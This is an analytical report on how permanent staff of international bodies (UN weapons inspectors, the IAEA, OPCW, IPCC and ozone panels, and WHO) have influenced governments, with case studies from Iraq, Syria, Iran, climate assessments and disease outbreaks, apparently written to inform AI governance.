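UNSCOM also depended on intelligence services for tips, equipment and surveillance flights, and some of them wanted something in return. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said that the Americans and others had pressed inspectors to look for things that served their own interests, including the whereabouts of Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. The spying made Iraq's complaints much harder to dismiss, though it didn't cause the quarrel, since Iraq had been obstructing inspectors since 1991.

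The council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, and Blix came out of retirement to lead it. Its inspectors were UN employees, and a share of Iraq's oil sales funded the commission, so no government paid their salaries. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but wouldn't trade inspection findings for it. The drawback was that intelligence services may keep their best material from people who give nothing back. Blix later said that tips from governments had led to finds at only three sites, none connected with weapons of mass destruction.

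Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, while the IAEA looked for nuclear work. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American and British leaders had cited an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, but ElBaradei reported that the documents about it were not authentic. His staff had established this after only a few weeks with the documents.

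Blix's report was less clear. He had found no banned stockpiles, but Iraq hadn't accounted for old chemical and biological material, and he wanted months more to investigate. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March. An American-led search after the war concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear programme but did not prevent the war. They may still have influenced the UN Security Council. The United States and Britain wanted a resolution authorising force but gave up when they couldn't find the votes, and the inspectors' reports gave hesitant governments a respectable reason to withhold their support. France and Russia would probably have opposed the resolution anyway.

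The inspectors had more effect on Iraq. UNMOVIC found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and in February Blix ordered Iraq to destroy its stock. Iraq had destroyed about 70 by the time the war began. It complied while an invasion force was gathering on its borders, and would very likely have ignored the same order five years earlier.

UNMOVIC was clearly better designed to keep the trust of governments that disliked the United States, but employing its own staff didn't give it any more power over the United States.

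### Naming the attackers in Syria

For years, OPCW staff could report that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a separate team to identify those responsible, and it blamed Syria's government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in late 2017. In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, gave the job to the organisation's own staff.

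The new team reported in April 2020 that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The members gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. It didn't, and in April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The earlier team had made similar findings without any such result, so the change in voting rules explains much of the difference. Many of the 87 governments had also blamed Syria long before the staff did, but they needed a finding they could all cite, and Syria's denials were less convincing against the OPCW than they would have been against an American accusation.

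The dispute over Douma shows how an inspectorate's own staff can challenge its findings. On 7 April 2018 an attack on Douma, a town near Damascus, killed 43 people. An OPCW fact-finding team visited and reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Leaked internal documents later showed that Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, had concluded that the two gas cylinders at the scene had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would point away from the Syrian government. They also showed that another inspector had complained that managers removed important doubts from an early draft.

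The OPCW replied in February 2020 with an inquiry into the leaks. It found that Henderson had only a minor supporting role and wasn't a member of the fact-finding team, and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis. The director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the report and said the two men couldn't accept that the evidence didn't support their views. The fact-finding team had also consulted three outside experts on the cylinders, whose separate calculations supported the conclusion that they had fallen from a height.

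The disagreement was scientific, so the OPCW had to answer the dissenters with evidence rather than an inquiry into a leak. A later OPCW investigation provided more evidence. In January 2023 the attribution team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. It had examined other explanations, including a staged attack, and rejected them. Two teams had now found against the dissenters on the use of chlorine, and the second had also done so on how the cylinders got there. But the OPCW had no procedure for publishing a minority view alongside its reply, so governments first learned of the disagreement from leaks, which Russia and Syria used to attack all of the OPCW's work in Syria.

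Naming the attackers had little visible effect on Syria's government. OPCW staff got much wider access to suspected weapons sites only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

### Iran: more reports and less access

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), who draw lessons for AI from several arms agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies*, argue that inspection has been vital to the IAEA. They contrast the agency with the treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspectors and under which defectors had to expose a secret Soviet programme. But outsiders were also the first to reveal Iran's secret enrichment plant publicly, when an exile group announced it in August 2002. The inspectors then confirmed the reports, measured what was there, and caught later false statements.

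After the exchange of November 2003, the board waited almost two years, until September 2005, to find Iran in non-compliance. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The council then ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour.

Staff had their most direct effect on governments under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran agreed to remove most of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to ship most of its enriched uranium abroad. Most sanctions would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done this. The agency did so in January 2016, and the sanctions ended the same day. Governments had agreed in advance what would follow from a technical finding, so the staff didn't have to persuade anyone. But they also had little room to decide differently if Iran kept its promises.

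The arrangement didn't bind governments for long. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, although staff were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then began to break the deal's limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a full assessment of Iran's undeclared nuclear material, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. Inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites, and Grossi told the board that Iran had not given "technically credible explanations" for them, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025). On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

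The finding gave the attackers a useful argument, but Israel had been preparing for months and very probably would have struck without it. Grossi said within days that his staff had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. In this case, the staff influenced the board through a report the board had requested, but had no visible influence over the decision to attack.

The attacks badly damaged the inspectors' work. The inspectors left Iran by the end of June, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* reports that on 20 November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information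 on Iran's uranium. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Iran had not yet let inspectors into the bombed sites under that agreement, so the board may not have lost much by voting.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors, who had waited 15 months after the finding, described the report as a step to "satisfy the Board's obligation under the Statute".

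According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to take new action because Russia and China now side with Iran and can veto it. A similar report led to sanctions after 2006. The staff's evidence in 2026 was at least as serious, so the different outcome is due mainly to changed relations among the permanent members.

Iran also disputes the basis of the referral. A foreign ministry spokesman said the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks may excuse some of the missing access since June 2025, but not the unexplained particles, which inspectors had found years earlier.

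By November 2026, staff knew less about Iran's programme than they had before the board's first vote. They last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent as of 13 June 2025, of which they had verified 432.9. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers told the board on 19 November that the agency had lost track of it for a year and a half. Grossi reported that in the previous quarter his inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which was undamaged.

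Staff can still learn a little from outside. In early 2026 they saw on commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly passing the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. They asked to go in, and Iran refused. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring couldn't go ahead while President Trump was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to see it, and they still don't know exactly where it is.

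## Does preparing the scientific assessment give staff influence?

Preparing a scientific assessment gives an organisation's permanent staff very little influence over the findings. Outside scientists write the text, and at some bodies governments then approve the summary sentence by sentence. Staff who organise an assessment work with published papers that any government can read, whereas nuclear inspectors collect their own samples and so know things that governments don't.

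The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) founded in 1988. It reviews thousands of papers for its 195 member governments, rather than doing its own research, and produces a full assessment every six or seven years.

### Who does what at the IPCC

Newspapers use "the IPCC" for five groups of people who do different jobs. The permanent secretariat in Geneva had 17 staff in March 2026, according to its progress report to the IPCC (2026). Separate technical support units help the three working groups, which cover climate science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (cutting emissions). Volunteer scientists write the reports, and about 700 people attended the current authors' first joint meeting, in Paris in December 2025. Governments meet as the Panel and decide by consensus. For each assessment,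 they elect a bureau of senior experts, including two co-chairs for each working group.

The procedures of the IPCC (2013) divide the work as follows. The secretariat's tasks also draw on its progress report.

| Stage | Who decides | What the secretariat does |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Governments, starting from a draft by invited experts | Invites people and handles travel |
| Choice of authors | The working group's bureau, mostly from lists of nominees | Keeps the lists and tells governments the names |
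| Chapters | The authors | Helps run the website for reviewers' comments |
| Draft summary for policymakers | The working group's co-chairs | Helps send drafts to governments |
| Final summary | Governments, line by line, after consulting the authors | Organises the session |

Governments accept the full chapters without going through them line by line, and the authors remain responsible for what the chapters say.

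The secretariat helps at every stage but makes none of the decisions. It arranged travel and visas for 251 of the people in Paris. When four complaints about errors in published reports arrived that winter, it registered them and other people judged them. The head of the secretariat is only an advisory member of the IPCC's Executive Committee, according to a list of staff functions (IPCC, 2018). According to committee minutes (IPCC, 2026), he "pleaded" for the secretariat to join planning meetings as early as possible, which Tolba probably wouldn't have had to do.

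The support units work more directly on the text. The scholarly chapter *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes a member of the climate science unit for the 2001 assessment. She scheduled the work and supported the chair, but she was also an author of the technical summary and was "making sure the science is ok". Someone in that position can easily affect which findings reach a draft summary and how they are worded.

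But the people in these units resemble seconded staff more than a permanent international secretariat. Twelve governments were supporting the units in late 2025, according to the IPCC (2025), and the IPCC wants at least one co-chair of each working group to come from a country that is ready to host a unit. The units also change with each assessment.

Governments start influencing a report years before they see its summary. *New assessment cycle*, another scholarly chapter, traces how both governments and experts use the outline, a "list of titles and bullet points", to affect the next report. If a government keeps a topic out of the outline, it may not have to dispute a finding on that topic five years later.

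### What governments removed in Berlin

Because the Panel approves summaries by consensus, one determined delegation can delay agreement on a sentence. Authors can object to wording that contradicts their chapters, but they can't stop governments from deleting a true statement.

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation. The authors' draft included figures that sorted countries by the World Bank's income groups. Emissions from upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, had grown until they roughly matched those of rich countries. The UN climate convention instead has a list of industrialised countries and expects more of them than of everyone else. Several developing countries saw the income groups as a step towards new obligations for themselves. After long arguments, governments removed the figures and the related text.

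People who had worked on the report soon took the dispute to the public. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that month that governments had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's section on that subject. He thought the result was really a summary *by* policymakers. In July the journal *Science* printed three responses from contributors to the report. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi wanted researchers to develop better ways of grouping countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha were more sympathetic to the objectors, arguing that the way authors present data has political implications. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, and Jan Minx, who ran its support unit, compared researchers to mapmakers and governments to navigators, and defended cooperation between them.

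The governments that objected won less than the complaints suggest, because the income figures stayed in the technical summary and the chapters, where anyone could cite them. Berlin was also unusual. Katharine Mach and colleagues found in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) that recent summaries grew by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval. Text shrank where the subject was politically sensitive and governments couldn't agree. In the one summary the researchers followed throughout, authors had made most of the changes before the final session began, largely to make the text clearer.

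The secretariat had no visible part in the Berlin dispute. If any staff affected the text, they probably belonged to Minx's unit, which Germany funded and a German research institute hosted.

### The standoff over the next reports

Governments can also weaken an assessment by not agreeing on when to publish it. Since January 2024, they have failed six times to set a timetable for the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the sixth attempt, in Addis Ababa in October, some governments want all three reports in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want the reports on impacts and mitigation published after the stocktake.

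*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the Addis Ababa meeting narrowed the choice to four schedules. The last report would appear in September 2028 on the fastest schedule and ten months later, in July 2029, on the slowest. Governments have been arguing about the schedule for nearly three years.

Bomzan, who writes for a network of campaign groups, sets out the argument for the later dates. The authors started work only in August 2025, so finishing in time for the stocktake would mean writing faster than ever before, and tying science to a negotiating calendar would politicise it. Also, only the climate science report would be ready by the end of the stocktake's technical phase in June 2028, whichever of the four schedules was chosen. That weakens the case for hurrying, although ministers could still use the other two reports at the stocktake's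 closing summit. Small island states want the reports for more immediate reasons, and one Pacific envoy told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty".

The IPCC's elected leaders tried to manage the dispute in March 2026 by leaving the timetable off the draft agenda for a meeting in Bangkok. Templeton and Wilkins (2026), in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, report that many governments objected. The chair, Jim Skea, said it was left off because he had seen no sign of flexibility. Governments put the item back, but by then some delegations had stayed at home and others had come without permission to negotiate. Skea is a scientist elected by governments, so even this attempt to set the agenda did not come from the staff.

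Delegates at the same meeting argued over the staff's minutes. Germany, supported by Belgium, complained that draft reports of earlier sessions didn't name the speakers. Saudi Arabia opposed saying how many countries had supported each position. A secretariat that has to negotiate its minutes will find it hard to add anything to a more important document without governments noticing.

The timetable then became a budget issue, because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one schedule. *Follow the money*, a chapter on environmental secretariats, points out that staff don't get paid unless a small group of budget delegates reaches agreement. The IPCC still had reserves, although in 2025 it received 3.8 million Swiss francs and spent 6.9 million. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes the shrinking reserves partly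 to the loss of American funding. But the secretariat can't spend what it has without an agreed budget, as the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks. Skea, who had told Inside Climate News in the spring that he had no "existential angst" about the money, was calling the situation "existential" by December.

The secretariat convened an online session on Skea's behalf from 1 to 3 December. More than 30 African countries warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten had managed to do so. The format of a meeting can therefore affect who negotiates, but the staff had few alternatives because the budget was due to run out on 31 December.

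Governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC cited a "constructive tone" in its press release, which Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the climate science group, called "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had warned that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided by the end of 2026. The countries that wanted later reports have probably secured them just by not agreeing to a timetable.

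### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol's member governments also depend on outside experts, but they don't approve the experts' text and can't rewrite it. Three panels report to them, covering ozone science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Governments choose the questions, nominate experts and appoint the panels' co-chairs. The treaty requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years in light of the panels' findings, though they can reject a finding.

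Several of the treaty's biggest changes followed the panels' work closely.

| What the panels found | What governments did next |
|---|---|
| 1989: chlorine would keep rising despite the 1987 cuts, and carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two industrial chemicals outside the treaty, were adding to it | 1990, London: agreed to end CFCs by 2000 and added both chemicals |
| 1991–92: ozone was thinning over populated regions, even in summer, and methyl bromide was contributing | 1992, Copenhagen: brought the end of CFCs forward to 1996 in industrialised countries and set the first limits on methyl bromide |
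| By 2014: HFCs, the gases that had replaced CFCs, would add substantially to global warming | 2016, Kigali: agreed to cut HFCs |

Governments would surely have tightened the CFC limits in 1990 even without the panels, so the order of events is weaker evidence of the panels' influence than it seems. Proof that CFCs damage the ozone layer came before the panels existed, and DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The panels made more difference to the two chemicals that the 1987 treaty had left out, since few ministers had heard of either.

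Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the technology panel. Its members included engineers from companies that used CFCs, and they could judge which uses had substitutes and how soon industry could switch. They also took solutions back to their employers. Such experts may protect their companies' interests, but governments could hardly have got this knowledge elsewhere.

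Independence didn't let the panels hurry governments. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, and agreement took seven years.

The ozone secretariat organised meetings and passed on the reports. The scientists who led the early science panels came largely from national agencies. Robert Watson, for example, worked for NASA. The United States therefore had a good deal of influence over the assessment without having to approve any of it.

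### Approval or independence?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts the dilemma simply. Too much government involvement costs an assessment its scientific credibility, while too little can make it irrelevant to policy. (The UN's scientific panel on AI leans towards independence.)

Government approval is supposed to make a finding harder to disown, but the evidence is mixed. In October 2018 governments approved an IPCC summary on 1.5 degrees of warming. Within days Britain asked its official advisers about a net-zero emissions target, and it put one into law the following June. But ministers had accepted the idea in 2016 and said in April 2018 that they would seek the advice once the report was out, so the report probably affected the timing more than the decision. Two months after the approval, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and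 Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

Text that governments never edited can have great influence too. A table in a chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report on mitigation showed that, under an ambitious global target, industrialised countries would need to cut emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. This range didn't appear in the summary for policymakers, but governments cited the pages containing it in a footnote to their decision at the Bali climate conference that December. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the range when it upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2020. The range was influential because it came from an IPCC report that governments had accepted as a whole, even though a few scientists had written it and diplomats had never gone through it line by line.

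Government approval is only one reason that assessments are cautious. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists had tended to underestimate key changes. Brysse and colleagues attributed this to scientists' own norms of restraint, which would also affect an independent panel.

The ozone panels advised on a few chemicals that industry could replace, while the IPCC deals with most of the economy, so the approval rule alone can't explain why the panels had more visible success. Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues, in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), compared assessments on several subjects and found that an assessment's influence depended on whether its intended users thought it relevant, credible and legitimate. The same assessment could satisfy one group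 of users but not another.

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, combines features of both models. Governments approve its summaries line by line, but a panel of experts oversees the choice of authors, and an assessment takes about three years. Its staff are also closer to the work than the IPCC's. The IPBES secretariat in Bonn housed the support unit for the 2019 global assessment, while the IPCC leaves hosting such units to national institutes. Governments approved the 2019 summary within a week, including the warning that about a million species face extinction. In 2022 the members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed to protect 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030. The assessment helped make the case for that target, but campaigners had been pressing for it before the assessment came out.

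### How much belongs to the staff?

If the IPCC's members had replaced the secretariat with a conference company before the current assessment began, fewer scientists from poor countries might have reached the meetings, since about a third of the people at the Paris meeting relied on the staff for travel and visas. That could affect which research the authors know and which regions they discuss. But the staff apply rules about who qualifies for support and don't choose the authors, and the main findings would be nearly the same.

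Losing the support units would do more harm, because the co-chairs are working scientists who would struggle without full-time help to turn thousands of pages into a summary or to answer governments' objections overnight. Different authors and co-chairs could reach different findings, at least where the research leaves room for judgement. The scientists therefore have nearly all the influence over content, and much of it belongs to the few who draft the summary and defend it in the approval session.

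The division between staff and outside authors would be different if the evidence weren't public. Much of the evidence about a frontier AI model is inside the company that built it. If staff could see that evidence and the outside authors couldn't, the staff would be more like nuclear inspectors than the IPCC's secretariat.

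## Can staff act before governments agree in an emergency?

Staff can raise an alarm before governments agree, but governments still decide whether to act on it. The WHO has raised several such alarms with very different results, although the institution changed little. In an outbreak, its director-general may have to decide over a weekend, without the time that WHO staff had to consult and lobby in the ordinary policy decisions Ege and colleagues studied.

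| Outbreak | Starting point | Global alert or declared emergency | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 10 February: the WHO's Beijing office receives an email about deaths in southern China | 12 March | 30 |
| Ebola, 2014 | 23 March: the WHO announces an outbreak in Guinea | 8 August | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019: staff see reports of pneumonia in Wuhan | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola, 2026 | 15 May: a laboratory in Kinshasa identifies the virus | 17 May | 2 |

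By this count, the much-praised SARS alert took as long as the much-criticised COVID-19 declaration. But in 2003 the staff had no clear authority to issue an alert.

### SARS: an alert without a mandate

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. The International Health Regulations, the treaty-like rules on reporting disease, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO could make recommendations under them only after a state had reported an outbreak. States often kept quiet to protect their reputation or trade, as Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen explain in *WHO decides on the exception?*

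Staff had worked around this since the 1990s by collecting reports from doctors' networks and the internet, and members had approved the practice in 2001. The February 2003 email described a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in a week. China replied that there had been 305 cases and five deaths, and didn't let a WHO team into Guangdong until April.

Better information came from elsewhere. In late February a WHO doctor in Hanoi, Carlo Urbani, saw a patient whose pneumonia soon spread among hospital staff. Within two weeks the WHO knew of similar outbreaks in Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto, according to its *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Three days later its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, called the disease a "worldwide health threat".

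On 2 April the WHO advised people to consider postponing travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. PBS NewsHour's *Travel Warning Issued Due to Flu-Like Illness* (2003) reported that the WHO had never before issued such advice because of a disease. On 23 April the WHO added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. David Heymann, its head of communicable diseases, told reporters that a case exported from Toronto had just infected five health workers in another country. He said the decision had taken longer because staff were still settling the criteria for such advice.

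The WHO informed Canada but didn't consult it. Canada protested, and Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva with a group of experts. The advice was meant to last three weeks, according to PBS NewsHour's *WHO Warns Against Travel to Toronto, Beijing Due to SARS* (2003). Brundtland announced its end after six days. According to UN News' *WHO to take Toronto off SARS precautionary travel advisory* (2003), she said that Toronto had fewer cases, that 20 days had passed since the last community transmission, and that Canada had given assurances about screening. By those figures, the last community transmission was two weeks before the WHO issued its advice.

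Fidler (2003), in *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control*, points out that Canada disputed this advisory but not the WHO's right to issue one. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen add that the affected states complained publicly while working to meet the WHO's criteria for removal from the list. This is strong evidence of influence, because the staff had no legal power over these states.

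The WHO also openly criticised China for withholding information, which was unusual for the organisation. On 20 April China dismissed its health minister and Beijing's mayor and raised the city's official case count about ninefold. The WHO was only one source of pressure, since a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, had already told foreign journalists about the hidden cases.

The March alert probably mattered more than the travel advice. The Independent reported that it led countries to find and isolate suspected cases quickly, although it came too late for Hong Kong and Toronto. Transmission stopped by July, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. SARS was relatively easy to contain, because patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill. But hospitals first had to know what to look for, and WHO staff were combining the reports from Vietnam, Hong Kong and Canada. The American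 disease control agency might have issued its own warning within days, though China would have found that easier to dismiss.

### What the 2005 regulations gave and took

The staff moved quickly to turn the precedent into a rule. In May 2003 the members asked the director-general to use unofficial reports and to alert the world to serious threats after informing the government concerned. The secretariat's draft would also have let staff send teams for on-the-spot studies after just informing the government. Fidler notes that the adopted text dropped this wording and calls for collaboration with national authorities.

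The members had been discussing new regulations since the mid-1990s, and SARS led them to agree. The version they adopted in 2005 covers any event that may become an international emergency, and states must report such events within 24 hours of assessing them. Under it, the WHO can also use information from other sources, and the director-general alone can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and issue temporary recommendations.

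Several rules limit this power. Staff must ask the affected state to verify an unofficial report before acting on it. The director-general must consult that state before declaring an emergency and, if they still disagree after 48 hours, must take the question to an emergency committee of outside experts, which only advises. The recommendations that follow a declaration aren't binding, although *The WHO's new emergency powers* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder, 2014) argues that governments treat them as authoritative in practice.

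Lawyers disagree about whether the staff gained from the regulations. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) trace them partly to the secretariat's "unprecedented self-assertion of executive powers" during SARS. Benvenisti (2020) thinks states passed up the chance to endorse what had worked in 2003, and left the WHO too weak to secure cooperation in the next crisis. Both are partly right, because Brundtland's successors had a much clearer right to raise an alarm, but they also had a procedure to follow, and cautious officials could wait for it.

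### Ebola, 2014: 138 days

On 31 March 2014, eight days after the WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the spread of the disease unprecedented. A WHO spokesman replied that the outbreak was still relatively small. In June the charity said the epidemic was out of control. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, when countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths.

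Staff had enough information. Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior officials discussed a declaration in early June, but they worried that it would anger the affected countries, harm their mining industries and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Chan received a memo warning that the countries might see a declaration as a hostile act.

The WHO was also short of people and money for outbreaks. *The Ebola Outbreak*, a journal article on global health governance, describes how years of budget limits led to staff cuts and moved resources to programmes that donors heavily influenced. These shortages help explain the weak response on the ground, but a declaration costs very little.

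An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam, reported in July 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It said the director-general and staff had not made the independent and courageous decisions that the early months called for. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. Nobody can say how many lives declaring the emergency in June would have saved, since the large foreign deployments began only in September, weeks after the actual declaration.

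### COVID-19: what staff couldn't see

The 2005 rules on unofficial reports worked more or less as intended when cases appeared in Wuhan. WHO staff learned of the cases from the internet on 31 December 2019 and asked China the next day to confirm them. China replied on 3 January, and on 5 January the WHO publicly reported 44 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause.

Staff couldn't learn from websites how easily the disease spread between people. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press show WHO officials complaining in early January that China was sharing too little. In public, the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, praised China's openness, apparently to keep the information coming. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly, and Tedros didn't declare an emergency. He then went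 to Beijing to see President Xi Jinping, and declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were about 80 cases in 18 countries outside China.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that the WHO's director-general could have declared the COVID-19 emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before he did. But it found that many governments waited through February to see what would happen, so the eight-day delay probably mattered less than the month that followed. COVID-19 was also harder to contain than SARS, because people could pass it on before they felt ill.

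Deference to China did cost the WHO some trust. The US administration accused it of serving Chinese interests and, as Jansen (2021) recounts, gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020 in a letter three sentences long. (The next president cancelled the withdrawal.)

### New rules and a faster declaration

The members amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for diseases that threaten to overwhelm health systems in several countries. If a state refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other states what it knows, as the marked-up version in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows. Recommendations remain non-binding, according to the German Federal Ministry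 of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*.

Eleven states rejected the amendments, though seven did so only until their parliaments approve them. The United States rejected them outright. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, considers the US rejection misguided.

The members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It relies on the regulations for declaring emergencies, so it gives staff no separate power to declare one, and it explicitly denies them any authority to order lockdowns or travel bans. It isn't in force because states must still ratify it. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they are still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines, and hope to finish it by May 2027.

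The first big test of the amended rules was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in May 2026. Tedros declared an emergency two days after the laboratory result, based on ten confirmed and 246 suspected cases, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). He said in remarks published by the WHO (2026) that no director-general had ever declared an emergency before convening the emergency committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

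He could have moved this fast without the new amendments. Under the 2005 text, if the affected state agrees there is an emergency, the director-general consults the committee on what to recommend. The committee considers the declaration itself only if the state disagrees. The quickest legal route therefore depends on the consent of the government with the most to lose, and in this case both governments cooperated.

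The declaration didn't stop the epidemic, which had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November, according to the WHO (2026). The virus had circulated undetected in a war zone before May, and there was no approved vaccine against it. Tedros said in August that it had "a big head start", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). A quick decision can't make up for late detection, though the epidemic might have been worse without the declaration.

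### What made early action possible

Information from outside the affected state seems close to essential. In 2003 the staff could bypass China because hospitals in several other places were reporting the same disease. In January 2020, by contrast, nearly all the cases, and the evidence on how the virus spread, were in China. But good outside information isn't enough, since staff had it for months during the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

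The director-general's temperament mattered a good deal. Brundtland was used to dealing with heads of government as equals, and she didn't need their votes because she had announced in 2002 that she wouldn't seek a second term. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf's panel recommended a single seven-year term, but ruling out re-election doesn't necessarily make a head bold. Chan was less bold in 2014, although she was also in her last permitted term. Tedros became more willing to act alone over time. In July 2022, just after his re-election, he declared an emergency over mpox even though nine of the committee's 15 members were against it.

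SARS also shows that staff can act without a legal trigger. But a trigger makes a clash with governments less risky for the head, who can point to a duty to decide, and it reduces arguments about whether the organisation has overstepped. It may be most useful to an ordinary head, since someone like Brundtland might act without one.

Staff depend on the affected state more for access than for money. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone contributed almost nothing to the WHO's budget, but staff needed their permission to work there and feared losing it. Canada contributed far more, but the WHO could risk offending it because staff could see cases from Toronto when they appeared in other countries.

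### The cost of a mistaken alarm

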